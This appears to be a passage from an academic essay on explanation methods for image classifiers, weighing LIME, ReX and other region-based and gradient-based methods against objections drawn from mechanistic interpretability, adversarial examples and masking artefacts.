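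Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients, require that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, an axiom they call implementation invariance. They reason that attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and that the network's wiring has no bearing on this division. Training can also produce different weights for the same function depending on where it started, and they do not want explanations to vary with the starting point.

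LIME satisfies the axiom, apart from sampling noise, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. If we treat each lamp as a patch, use black as the replacement value and weight all masks equally, the left lamp gets a coefficient of 0.65 and the right lamp 0.15 for both networks.

On the mechanistic view, the two networks need different explanations because their hidden units do different jobs. If an engineer disables the hidden unit, $N_1$ still returns 0.8 for this photograph, but $N_2$ returns 0.3.

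Whether a network's internals matter depends on the purpose of the explanation. If two networks give the same output for every medical scan but compute it differently, a patient has no reason to care which one read hers, and a regulator comparing how the two products behave can ignore their internals. An engineer who wants to shrink, retrain or edit a network cannot ignore them, because the same change may be harmless in one network but ruin the other.

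Studying the internals of two networks may reveal that they will behave differently on untried inputs, but not if they compute the same function, since they will then agree on every input. In practice, an engineer knows only that two networks agreed on the pictures she tested. The pocket calculator that carries digits and the one with a stored table agree on every sum in the table, but they may differ on the first sum outside it, and only someone who had opened both could foresee this. The axiom assumes that two networks agree on every input, which outside testing cannot establish for an ordinary image classifier.

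### Two classifiers that rely on the same ear

Two classifiers can have the same region explanation for one photograph but classify some pictures differently. For example, both might recognise a fox by its ear, one from the pointed outline and the other from the texture of the fur. Colaço and colleagues mention a well-known real case, the "texture bias" of image networks, which often rely on texture where people rely on shape.

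If an analyst covers a square around the ear, both classifiers' scores fall, and a map of regions highlights the same square for each. She therefore cannot use the maps to tell the classifiers apart. Colin and colleagues suspected the same difficulty in their fox task.

The analyst can still separate the classifiers without opening either of them. She cuts the square into small tiles and shuffles them, which destroys the outline but leaves most of the fur texture. She can also do the reverse, keeping the outline and filling the ear with a smooth colour. In an idealised case the scores might be:

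| Picture | Classifier that uses shape | Classifier that uses texture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Square around the ear covered | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Square cut into tiles and shuffled | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Outline kept, fur replaced by smooth colour | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Real results would be less clear, because shuffling creates new edges between the tiles, and these might lower the score by themselves. The analyst could check for this by shuffling a square of the same size elsewhere on the animal. If the score hardly changes there, the new edges probably did not cause the drop at the ear.

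The complaint that a map does not show what the network detected is therefore partly an objection to explaining by region, rather than to black-box access. Outside tests are limited, though, because the analyst has to think of shape and texture before she can test for them. If the network responded to something she had no name for, she would not know what to change in the image. Looking at the neurons that respond to the ear might give her the idea.

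### Causal explanations without opening the network

The best reply to the mechanistic argument is to agree that an explanation must name causes but deny that the causes must be inside the network. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) starts from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causation. In that theory, whether one thing causes another depends on a model made of chosen variables and the equations that connect them. Changing a variable and following the equations shows which other variables depend on it.

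Their model of a classifier has two layers. One contains a variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if a masking value replaces it. The other contains a single output variable, which is 1 if the classifier gives the masked picture the same top label as the original. The equation that links the two layers combines all the network's internal steps, so the model doesn't represent them individually.

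An explanation is then a smallest sufficient set of pixels, in the sense that nothing can be left out of it. Let $x_S$ be the picture in which only the pixels in the set $S$ keep their values, and let $N(x)$ be the top label for picture $x$. The set $S$ explains the label if

$$N(x_S) = N(x) \quad \text{and} \quad N(x_T) \neq N(x) \ \text{ for every } T \subsetneq S$$

so the pixels in $S$ are enough to produce the label, and no smaller selection from them is.

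This definition separates two bicycle detectors that LIME could not tell apart, the one that needs both wheels and the one that needs either:

| Detector | LIME coefficients, equal weights | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B | 1/2 and 1/2 | A and B together |
| Needs either A or B | 1/2 and 1/2 | A alone; B alone |
| Needs both or neither | 0 and 0 | The empty set |

For the both-or-neither detector, the explanation is empty because the fully masked picture already gets the original label. The empty explanation is still useful because it shows that the masking value itself triggers the detector. So a black-box method can show how a classifier combines evidence, at least in simple cases.

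In the fox example, the definition might even distinguish a classifier that relies on shape from one that relies on texture. A small piece of fur from inside the ear could be enough for the texture classifier, but the shape classifier would need pixels along the outline.

Finding exact explanations is impractical. Chockler and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of pixels is a minimal explanation is co-NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their tool, ReX, therefore approximates. It divides the picture into four random rectangles and queries the classifier with different combinations of them visible. A rectangle scores higher if it needs fewer other rectangles to produce the label. ReX then divides the promising rectangles again and repeats the process until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels. It does this from 20 random starting divisions and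 ranks the pixels by their average scores. Finally, it adds pixels in that order to a fully masked picture until the original label returns. The resulting set is always sufficient to produce the label but may contain some unnecessary pixels.

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools on ImageNet photographs. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides a picture into square patches and relates them to one another. The figures give the average size of an explanation as a percentage of the picture:

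| Tool | Access | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | Outputs only | 3.3 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| LIME | Outputs only | 6.5 | 4.9 | 22.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | 66.9 | 43.6 | 54.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Internal layers and gradients | 4.9 | 3.4 | 62.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 40.6 | 34.1 | 47.1 |

ReX produced the smallest explanations for all three networks. Chockler and colleagues report an overall average size of 3 to 5%, which holds for the two convolutional networks but not for the transformer. ReX also had the best insertion score on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, while LIME did better on the transformer (0.73 against ReX's 0.69). ReX took about six seconds per explanation, while Grad-CAM took about four, nearly all of it spent turning its heatmap into a sufficient set.

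The comparison favours ReX in that the other tools do not look for sufficient sets. To compare them, Chockler and colleagues put each tool's ranking through ReX's final step and measured the result, so a tool that ranks pixels well for another purpose can still do badly. Grad-CAM's inventors designed it for convolutional networks, so its result on the transformer may have little to do with white-box access in general.

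More importantly for the mechanistic argument, the white-box tools in the comparison also produce maps of regions. The results suggest that finding a small set of influential pixels does not require white-box access. The comparison does not test ReX against an account of a circuit, which would answer a different question.

The two-layer model gives real causes of the label, in enough detail for someone asking about the picture but not for someone who wants to repair the network. A mechanist can object that it leaves out the steps she wants explained. It does, but her first premise does not say how detailed a causal account must be. A doctor can correctly say that a virus caused a fever without tracing the chemistry.

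ReX also supports only half of the disputed claim. Its explanations are always parts of the input, but Chockler and colleagues want them to show the information a model uses, even if people don't find it intuitive. For one photograph of a ladybird, the explanation covers less than 1% of the picture.

### Several sufficient explanations for one picture

A picture can contain more than one set of pixels sufficient for its label. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) gives the example of a photograph that ResNet50 labels "racket". The paper's tool, MULTEX, found three small parts of the photograph that each get this label on their own. Two include part of the racket and score about 0.23. The third is a piece of the tennis player's shorts and scores 0.25.

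A user who saw only one of the explanations that include the racket would have no reason to worry. MULTEX finds the other explanations by ranking the pixels much as ReX does, then moving a circular spotlight over the picture and showing the classifier only the pixels under it. When the classifier returns the original label, MULTEX removes the unnecessary pixels and keeps the rest as an explanation.

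For ResNet50, MULTEX found at least two explanations with no pixels in common for 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs. When Chockler and colleagues also required each explanation to reach 90% of the original picture's score, the share fell to 48%. The remaining photographs may have further explanations that the search missed.

If explanations may overlap, a single image can in theory have an enormous number of them. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "green" when at least half its pixels are green, and the picture is green all over. Any half of the pixels is a minimal explanation. A picture of four pixels has six explanations, and one of 20 pixels has 184,756. No user could read them all, so a tool has to choose which to show.

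The shorts are sufficient by themselves to produce the "racket" label, but this does not prove that they affected the answer for the whole photograph. To test that, an analyst could hide the shorts and see whether the "racket" score falls, then hide the racket and see whether the label stays the same. She would still have to look inside ResNet50 to learn whether it has one feature that responds to both rackets and shorts or two separate features. This matters for a repair because disabling a shared feature would also make the network worse at recognising real rackets.

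### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 paper that for high-stakes decisions people should use models they can understand directly instead of explaining black boxes, whether by regions or by their internals. She reasons that a separate explanation cannot match the model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. Kästner and Crook cite her complaint that existing methods give too little detail about what a black box is doing, but they call for closer study of networks, whereas she would avoid black-box networks where mistakes are serious. Her advice is easiest to follow when the data come in tables, because a short set of rules may then predict as well as a network. For photographs, Rudin and her colleagues have built classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images and add up the similarities, so the comparison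 is part of the decision. The user can see which parts matched, but a neural network still computes how similar they are. Following her advice may reduce accuracy, which worried Ribeiro and colleagues, and it does not help a hospital that already depends on a network it did not build.

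## The objection from features people cannot see

A map of image regions leaves out the steps inside the network, but one might still hope that it correctly reports which evidence in the picture the network used. Adversarial examples cast doubt on that too. The objection has three steps:

1. A change too small for people to see can reverse a classifier's answer.
2. So the classifier uses evidence that people cannot see.
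3. So an explanation in terms of visible parts misstates that evidence or leaves it out.

### How invisible changes add up

A linear classifier is enough to show how an invisible change can have a large effect. Suppose it takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, multiplies each of the 150,528 brightness values (between 0 and 1) by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights have an average absolute size of 0.01. An attacker changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, going up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, by a total of

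$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic formula, increasing the score from −2.95 to 2.95 raises the probability of "cat" from 5% to 95%. If all the weights were the same size and the attacker chose the direction of each change by a coin flip, the score would typically move by only about 0.015 instead of 5.9.

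If the picture is divided into 50 equal superpixels and the weights are spread evenly among them, each superpixel contributes about 0.12 to the shift. An analyst who runs LIME before and after the attack, with a fixed grey as the replacement value, will find that every coefficient has risen by about 0.12 and the ranking is unchanged. The display would show the same five patches whether the classifier gave the picture a 5% or a 95% chance of being a cat. The coefficients do reflect the change, since they add up to 5.9 more than before, but no patch stands out because all of them contributed equally.

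Deep networks are also easy to fool, and recent work suggests that this problem is far from solved. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied a standard network that classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. To find out why, they generated many pictures by starting from random noise and adjusting it until a network assigned it to a category with more than 90% confidence. They then measured in how many independent directions these pictures varied.

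The pictures that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet confidently assigned to a single category varied in over 130,000 of a possible 150,528 dimensions, while real photographs of one category varied in only about 20. CLIP gave similar results, and its figures for a meaningless string of letters were indistinguishable from those for "a photo of a bedroom". Much of this breadth comes from the noise that began each search, which already varied in every dimension. But the pictures kept that breadth, which suggests that almost any starting point is close to something the network classifies as a "cat". Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets of confidently classified pictures, but even the most robust network's sets were far larger than the corresponding sets of natural images.

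### Patterns that predict the label

None of this shows that a classifier uses invisible evidence when nobody is attacking it. The weights in the linear example might be accidents of training that don't help predict whether an image shows a cat, and an attacker could still exploit them.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of the patterns attackers exploit do predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that takes a picture $x$ to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two categories, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

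$$E[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, such as all changes too small to notice:

$$E\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Suppose $y \cdot f(x)$ averages 0.3. If an attacker can lower that average by at most 0.1, it stays positive and the feature is robust. If she can lower it by 0.5, it becomes −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong category.

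To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For each training picture, they chose a new category at random, changed the picture very slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that category, and gave it the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

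If the tiny changes had carried no real information about the categories, the new network would have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on a nine-category version of ImageNet. It did much better:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
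| Altered pictures, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row reports a check for robust feature leakage, in which a tiny change slightly strengthens a visible, robust feature of the new category and the network learns from that feature. Ilyas and colleagues also assigned new labels by a fixed rule, for example labelling every dog "cat". A network that learned from the visible dogs would then call dogs in the test pictures cats, so visible features would lower its accuracy. The trained network's accuracy was still far above chance.

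Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". They add that methods that push explanations towards what people expect to see will hide features the model relies on. They propose changing how the network is trained.

Networks still learn the kind of features found in 2019. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of medical images. Networks trained only on the altered pictures beat guessing on all five. They reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where it gives 50%. Because Mouton and colleagues chose the new labels at random, robust feature leakage may have raised these figures somewhat.

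They also estimated how much the invisible patterns contribute to ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training exposes a network to worst-case changes, which discourages it from relying on non-robust features. It lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures by 2 to 12 percentage points. When Mouton and colleagues blurred the test pictures, added noise or altered their contrast, the adversarially trained networks usually did better than ordinary ones. On retinal scans they scored 60.90%, compared with 27.72% for ordinary networks. The study used small convolutional networks and pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, so it is weak evidence of how much large current models depend on such patterns.

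### What an attack reveals about an ordinary decision

Even if networks learn patterns people cannot see, a particular adversarial example may not use them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that networks can learn from the pictures with wrong-looking labels, but distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

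Such bugs could arise through superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has neurons. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 categories from only 512 numbers. The directions for different features therefore overlap, and when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of ten others, and all ten are fully active, the network registers that feature at a strength of 1 even though it is absent from the picture. This rarely causes trouble in ordinary pictures, because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) defends a similar account.

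If superposition explains an attack, the attack reveals a weakness in the network but not the evidence the network used on the original photograph. An invisible change that reverses the answer therefore does not always show that the classifier uses invisible evidence. The experiments with wrong-looking labels are better evidence that it does, because in them the invisible patterns help a network classify unaltered pictures.

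Another reply is that the patterns are real but not foreign to human vision. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They tested this by training networks on pictures with labels that looked wrong to people, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that the networks learned mainly non-robust features. They then built test pictures in which only robust features were informative, by adjusting a random picture until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to, say, a picture of a particular dog.

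If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, networks that had learned only non-robust features should have scored no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with random labels scored 21 to 23%. Those trained with labels assigned by a fixed rule, which should push accuracy below chance, scored 11 to 14%. On the nine-category ImageNet set, the figures were 24 to 31% with random labels and 22 to 24% with fixed-rule labels.

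So some non-robust features are entangled with visible ones, and a region map that highlights a dog's face may be more accurate than Ilyas and colleagues imply. But the overlap looks partial, because the CIFAR-10 network trained with random labels scored 46.8% on ordinary test pictures, about twice its score on the rebuilt ones. Some of that gap arises because the rebuilt pictures are harder even for a standard network.

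### Unaltered pixels that mean nothing to people

Carter, Jain and colleagues found in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) that real photographs raise a similar difficulty to adversarial examples, which a defender of region explanations might set aside as artificial. Like ReX, they searched for small sets of pixels that were enough for a confident answer. They removed the least important pixels from a picture step by step, replacing them with the average value over all images and leaving the remaining pixels unaltered.

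On CIFAR-10, networks needed on average less than 5% of a picture to give the same answer with at least 99% confidence. When Carter and colleagues kept only a selected 5% of each test picture, a ResNet20 network classified 92.48% correctly, compared with 92.52% on full pictures. With a random 5% of the pixels, it scored about 10%, no better than guessing. Four people who looked at 100 of the selected subsets identified 19.2% on average, compared with about 94% for full pictures.

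On ImageNet photographs, Inception v3 needed about 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels were often in the background or along the borders. They were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table in a photograph of a pizza, and in the sky in one of a traffic light.

To test whether the networks were merely overconfident about strange inputs, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the 5% subsets alone and tested them on the matching subsets of the test pictures. The new networks scored 92.49%, so the subsets clearly carry information about the categories. However, the procedure had chosen the pixels that best supported the original network's answer, and that choice could itself help a new network recover the answer. Networks trained on random 5% subsets, where the choice of pixels cannot reveal the answer, reached about 50%, so even randomly chosen pixels carry far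 more information for a network than a person would expect.

People can see all the pixels here, but they cannot recognise what the pixels are evidence of. A map that highlights the sky behind a traffic light may be faithful without being plausible, like the heatmap over the snow behind a husky. Carter and colleagues warn that methods biased towards what people expect could hide the problem and convince users that a model works as intended.

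### Whether people can make sense of adversarial images

The objection depends on a sharp distinction between what networks detect and what people see. Chaz Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou questioned that distinction in 2019 using "fooling images", which are abstract patterns or static that a network confidently labels as, for example, a penguin. When people were shown these images with a list of 48 possible labels, about 90% of them chose the network's label more often than chance would predict.

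Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found much weaker agreement. In the original analysis, a participant counted as agreeing with the network if she matched its label on as few as 2 of 48 images. By that method, 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree. On average, participants chose the network's label for about 10% of the images, compared with about 2% from guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched it on a majority of images.

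Dujmović and colleagues ran five experiments. In one, 200 people chose among four labels for each of ten fooling images. When the other three labels were chosen at random, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other three named objects that shared some visible property with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For example, an orange curve that the network called a volcano could equally have been a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. People seem to have used colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely labels. For a set of images resembling television static, agreement was no better than chance on any image.

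Some evidence suggests that people are slightly sensitive to the changes in adversarial photographs. Dujmović and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues flashed altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds. People became a little more likely to see a cat as a dog if the change pushed a network towards "dog", but their accuracy fell by less than 10%. So "cannot see" is too strong for some of these patterns, but a viewer still could not name them or check them in an explanation.

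### Finding invisible evidence on a map

Even if a classifier uses evidence people cannot see, a region explanation may still locate that evidence correctly. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by confining adversarial changes to a known part of the picture. They divided 112 of their own photographs into regions by colour and attacked up to ten of the largest regions in each, one at a time, to make Inception v3 classify the photograph as "wolf spider". This produced 608 successful adversarial examples, including a photograph of flowers in which only one blossom had changed.

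They compared LIME with two gradient-based methods, plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. For each example they took LIME's top 1 to 20 superpixels, selected the same number of pixels with each of the other methods, and measured the overlap with the attacked region using the Jaccard index. When they ranked the three methods from 1 (best) to 3, LIME averaged 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and plain gradients 2.58. All three did clearly better than random selection.

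LIME succeeded because painting over the altered blossom removes the attacker's changes and lowers the "wolf spider" score. The comparison also favors LIME, because the attacked regions were continuous patches, like superpixels, while gradients tend to pick out scattered pixels. The ranks compare the methods but don't measure how closely any map matched the attacked region. All three methods also marked pixels outside that region, and Göpfert and colleagues point out that these pixels may have contributed to the classifier's answer.

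LIME can therefore locate invisible evidence when it is concentrated in one place. In the linear example, where the evidence was spread evenly over the picture, LIME's ranking was uninformative. Even a perfect map of the flower photograph would puzzle a viewer, because it would mark an ordinary blossom as the reason for the label "wolf spider".

Like the maps that could not separate the two fox classifiers, a LIME coefficient does not show which property of a patch mattered. If a dog's ear adds 0.1 to the "dog" score through its shape and 0.2 through a faint pattern in the fur, LIME correctly assigns the ear 0.3. Viewers make a mistake if they conclude from this that the classifier recognised the ear. The objection that region explanations misstate the evidence is therefore too strong, but they do leave out which properties of the region the classifier used.

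### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

An explanation could instead describe a change that would have altered the answer. In 2018, Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed such counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000. She can understand this without knowing anything about the model.

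Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that the computation behind this advice also produces adversarial examples. Both look for the input $x'$ closest to the original $x$ that gets a different answer:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq f(x)$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the inputs. For a loan application, the result is helpful advice. For a photograph, it is usually a faint layer of noise that explains nothing to a person.

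Wachter and colleagues had noticed the connection and gave two reasons for the difference. First, research on adversarial examples generally used distances that favour tiny changes to many inputs, whereas a good explanation should change only a few. Second, adversarial images are not "possible worlds", because they would not arise naturally. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Other researchers had found that changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a network, and identifying that pixel explains no more than the noise did. People also encounter manipulated images all the time, and some adversarial images still work when printed and photographed.

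Their own answer is that income means something to the applicant, while the redness of one pixel means nothing to the viewer. They suggest looking for meaningful quantities in a network's hidden layers. An explanation might then be that a picture was labelled "building" because a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and that at 0.87 the label would have been "car". But they concede that few neurons seem to have a clear meaning.

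Browne and Swift's argument supports using meaningful terms, but those terms need not come from inside the network. "If the lesion had been a different colour, the network would have called it benign keratosis" is also a counterfactual, and the researchers who built LIMEcraft tested one like it by editing the photograph. A counterfactual like this requires a way to change the picture in steps that people can name, instead of one pixel at a time.

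Elliott, Law and Russell, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, try to make the search itself produce something more meaningful. They suspect that many adversarial changes work by exploiting a network's instability, since a tiny change can grow as it passes from layer to layer. They therefore penalise changes to the activations of hidden layers as well as to the pixels. Let $M(x')$ be the original category's score minus the highest score of any other category, so that the label changes when $M$ falls below zero. The method minimises

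$$\big(M(x') - T\big)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l \in L} \big\| C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x) \big\|^2 + \lambda \,\| x' - x \|^2$$

Here $T$ is a negative target for the margin, $C^{(l)}$ gives the activations of layer $l$, and $L$ is the set of layers to protect. The constants $\lambda'$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the two penalties. The heatmap shows how much each pixel changed.

The penalty concentrates the changes on objects and leaves most of the background unchanged. When Elliott and colleagues used the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects, the error rate was 0.43 with the penalty and 0.46 without. The most altered point lay on the right object 85.1% of the time with the penalty and 81.2% without. The penalty also improved the deletion score from 0.10 to 0.07, the best score of any method they tested.

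The deletion score is the most relevant of these results, because the other two give a map a higher score for falling on the object. If a classifier relied on the sky to recognise a traffic light, a faithful map would fail both tests. Carter and colleagues warn about this bias towards people's expectations.

The changes are also invisible. The heatmap shows that the butterfly mattered and not the flowers behind it, but the altered butterfly looks the same as the original, so a viewer cannot see what would have had to be different. Elliott and colleagues take this to suggest that instability is only part of the explanation for adversarial examples. Many tiny changes can still add up, as in the linear classifier. Their method also needs white-box access.

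### "Perceptible" and "in the input"

All this evidence counts mainly against the "perceptible" part of the disputed claim, because patterns people cannot see are still in the input. A complete explanation of the linear classifier would list the 150,528 brightness values and their weights. It would be entirely faithful and refer only to the input, but nobody could use it. Carter and colleagues' small sets of pixels are also parts of the input that people cannot interpret.

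A defender of the "perceptible" half can reply that it sets a standard for good explanations, and that a network which cannot meet it is at fault. On this view, a hospital that needs to check a classifier's reasons should not use one that relies on invisible patterns. Adversarial training partly addresses the problem, but Mouton and colleagues put the loss in accuracy at 2 to 12 points. In their CT scan example, an ordinary network's gradient map looked like noise, while an adversarially trained network's map concentrated on anatomy around the kidney.

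But a network that resists tiny changes may still rely on evidence people would not recognise. Carter and colleagues examined an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that it also gave confident answers from small sets of pixels that looked meaningless.

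## The objection from masked images the network never met

To explain how a classifier handles a photograph, LIME queries the classifier with copies in which some regions are masked. In one copy, for example, flat polygons might cover a dog's muzzle and half the sofa. An ordinary training set contains nothing like this, but the classifier still returns a score, and LIME uses that score as evidence about how the classifier handles the original photograph.

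### How far the queries are from the photograph

One of the pictures that Garreau and Mardaoui use to illustrate the default software has 72 superpixels. With a coin flip for each, the number of hidden patches has

$$\text{mean} = 72 \times \tfrac12 = 36, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{72 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} \approx 4.2$$

Even the lightest of 1,000 random masks will typically hide about 22, nearly a third of the total.

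The weights do little to correct this, since a half-covered picture still gets a weight of about 0.50, compared with 1 for the original. Narrowing the bandwidth from 0.25 to 0.1 would reduce that weight to about 0.01. But the fit would then depend heavily on the few queries that hide the fewest patches, and even those hide about a third of the patches.

The default surrogate is therefore local only in that every query is an altered copy of this one photograph. *GLIME* (2023) adds that the weighting makes explanations unstable, and proposes drawing samples that are already close to the original.

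However, an explanation built from queries that stay close to the photograph can miss evidence that appears in more than one patch. Suppose the software hid each of the 72 patches with probability 0.05, or between three and four per query on average. The queries would look much more like the photograph. If a network can recognise a parrot from either eye, and the eyes lie in different patches, only one query in 400 would hide both, compared with one in four by default. The explanation would tend to miss the eyes, as an occlusion map does.

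### What the paint does to the score

When LIME paints over a patch, it removes what the patch showed but also adds a flat shape with sharp edges. LIME attributes the whole change in the classifier's score to the missing content. If the paint lowered the score by the same amount wherever it was applied, every coefficient would rise equally and the ranking of patches would stay the same. The problem is worse when painting over a few patches is enough to bring the score close to zero, because almost every masked image then gets about the same score and the surrogate has no variation to fit.

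Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) give an example of this in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. ResNet-50 scored a photograph of a freight car 0.832 for the correct category. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the score to 0.391, while one of LIME's masks, which greyed out much of the background but left the car visible, lowered it to 0.003.

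They also ran LIME on 200 photographs with 500 queries each. For about 20.5% of the resulting 100,000 pictures, the network's top answer was one of three categories out of 1,000: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. "Jigsaw puzzle" is a reasonable description of a photograph broken up by grey shapes, but it doesn't show which part of a dog the network relied on.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call such distortions missingness bias. They blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and ran the results through a ResNet-50. The network classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Once a quarter of a picture was black, the network's predictions were mostly unrelated to its original one. LIME's default masks hide about half of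 a picture.

To find out whether this affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs. For the ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little better than random ones would. An analyst who switched from grey to black could therefore get a substantially different explanation of the same decision.

Painting over superpixels can also remove too little information. Sokol and Flach hid all but one superpixel of a photograph that a classifier had labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. The probability fell to 9% when they painted the hidden superpixels black, but only to 77% when they filled each one with its mean colour, which is LIME's default. This was because slight differences in colour between neighbouring superpixels preserved the edges in the picture.

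The consequences could be serious in medicine. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly classified as "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classification changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An explanation method that learns from such outputs can treat the irrelevant parts as evidence for the tumour. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can also build a model that behaves differently on such artificial inputs to make its explanation misleading.

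### Masks that exploit artefacts

LIME draws its masks at random, so it produces these effects only by chance. A method that searches for the most effective mask tends to find them. Fong and Vedaldi found that their search, when unconstrained, produced masks that exploited quirks of the network. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added fine swirls along the rim. In another photograph, it added sharp shapes to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised. Both masks lowered the score in much the way an adversarial example does.

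They therefore constrained the search. If $m(u)$ is 1 where the mask keeps pixel $u$ and 0 where it deletes it, the method minimises

$$\lambda_1 \|1 - m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + E_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot - \tau), m))\big]$$

The term with $\lambda_1$ keeps the deleted area small, and the term with $\lambda_2$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring values of the mask ($\beta$ sets how severely). The last term is the score for category $c$ after $\Phi$ applies the mask, averaged over small random shifts $\tau$ of the picture. A mask that works only when it lines up with particular pixels does badly on that average. Fong and Vedaldi also search for a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it, so the mask cannot contain fine patterns.

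These constraints would not solve the problem for LIME, because the black squares that confused Jain and colleagues' network had no fine detail and were not designed to exploit its weaknesses. Fong and Vedaldi found that blurring produces fewer artefacts than flat colour or noise. But blurring often leaves the object recognisable. When Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred 2,000 photographs, the classifier's score for the correct category still averaged 0.32.

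### Removing pixels and retraining

Researchers who judge explanations by the deletion score face the same ambiguity, since a falling score may reflect lost evidence or an unfamiliar picture. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated the two by retraining the network. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces a share of the pixels in every training and test picture with the mean colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. The results for ImageNet, when they chose 90% of the pixels at random, were:

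| Network | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on full pictures | Full | 76.68% |
| Trained on full pictures | 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| Trained on altered pictures | 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

The altered pictures evidently still contained enough information to classify most of them correctly. Most of the original network's sharp drop in accuracy therefore came from the pictures' unfamiliar appearance.

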